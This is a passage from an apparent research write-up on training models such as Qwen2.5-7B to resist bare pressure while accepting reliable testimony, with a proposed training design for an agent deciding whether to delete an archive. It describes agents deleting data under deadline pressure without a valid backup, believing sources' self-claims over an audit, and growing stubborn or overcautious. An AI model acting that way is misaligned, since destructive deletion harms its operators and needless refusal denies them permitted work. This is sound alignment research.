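The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B to resist bare pressure and accept testimony from a source, using examples that never required it to consider reliability. As they gave accepting testimony more weight, the model's acceptance of reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, but its rejection of useless ones fell from 85% to 0%. The untrained model had been better at telling them apart, accepting 67% of reliable sources and rejecting 52% of useless ones.

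Training with DPO on examples that varied both $r$ and $p$ worked much better. The model made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64%, and required a more reliable source when its own answer was stronger. Supervised training on the same correct responses reached only 50%. BCT is also supervised imitation, so it may have the same weakness. However, this result comes from one artificial benchmark, and imitation did nearly as well as DPO in Lee and colleagues' household tasks.

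The trained model also believed what sources said about themselves. When a source's claimed reliability figure conflicted with an independent audit, the model followed the audit in only 25% of cases, down from 46% before training. A database agent with the same flaw might accept an engineer's assurance that the backup is fine even though the backup log shows it failed.

### A proposal for agents: pairs with different right actions

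A developer could apply these lessons by adding the backup log to both sides of a pair. This is a proposal that nobody seems to have tested. Each situation would have four versions, and the right action would depend only on the log and the approval:

| | No demo | Demo in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No backup log | Ask | Ask |
| Successful test restore and approval | Delete | Delete |

Consistency training would compare the versions within each row, using the one without the demo as the anchor. The loss wouldn't need to change. In the first row, the agent would learn not to treat the demo as a reason to delete the archive. In the second, it would learn to keep acting on the log when someone also mentions a demo. The developer would first have to check that the agent deletes the archive when it sees the log and no demo is mentioned, since otherwise the second row would have a bad anchor.

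The agent might still learn to delete whenever a prompt contains a log, just as Qwen2.5-7B accepted testimony from any source. To prevent this, the developer could add versions in which the log looks similar but shows a failed restore or covers a different folder, so the right action is to ask. Some versions should also contain a log that contradicts the engineer, which Yang and Yeung suggest as the remedy for their model's trust in false claims.

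Llama 3.1 8B became stubborn when Yang and Yeung trained it on a mix with too many cases of keeping the original answer. The training data should therefore include about as many situations where the agent should go ahead as where it should stop, and deadlines should be equally common in both.

Developers may not need to build every version of every situation, which would take a lot of work. Yang and Yeung also trained a model whose examples of switching and keeping came from different questions. It made the right decision 80% of the time, compared with 85% when both came from the same questions. A developer could perhaps use some servers only for situations with a good backup and others only for situations without one, as long as nothing else distinguishes the two groups.

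If imitation proves too weak, the developer could use DPO on the same data. The preferred action would be to ask when there is no valid log and to delete when there is one. Rate matching could also work, because it would pull the deletion rate under pressure towards a low target in the first case and a high target in the second.

The test should use new situations and report how often the agent deletes the archive in each of the four versions. Suppose training reduces deletions under pressure from 40% to 10% when there is no backup, but also from 95% to 70% when there is a good log and approval. The caution gap would look much better, but justified deletions would have fallen by 25 percentage points and unjustified deletions by 30. That ratio of 0.83 fails Gupta and colleagues' criterion of 0.5.
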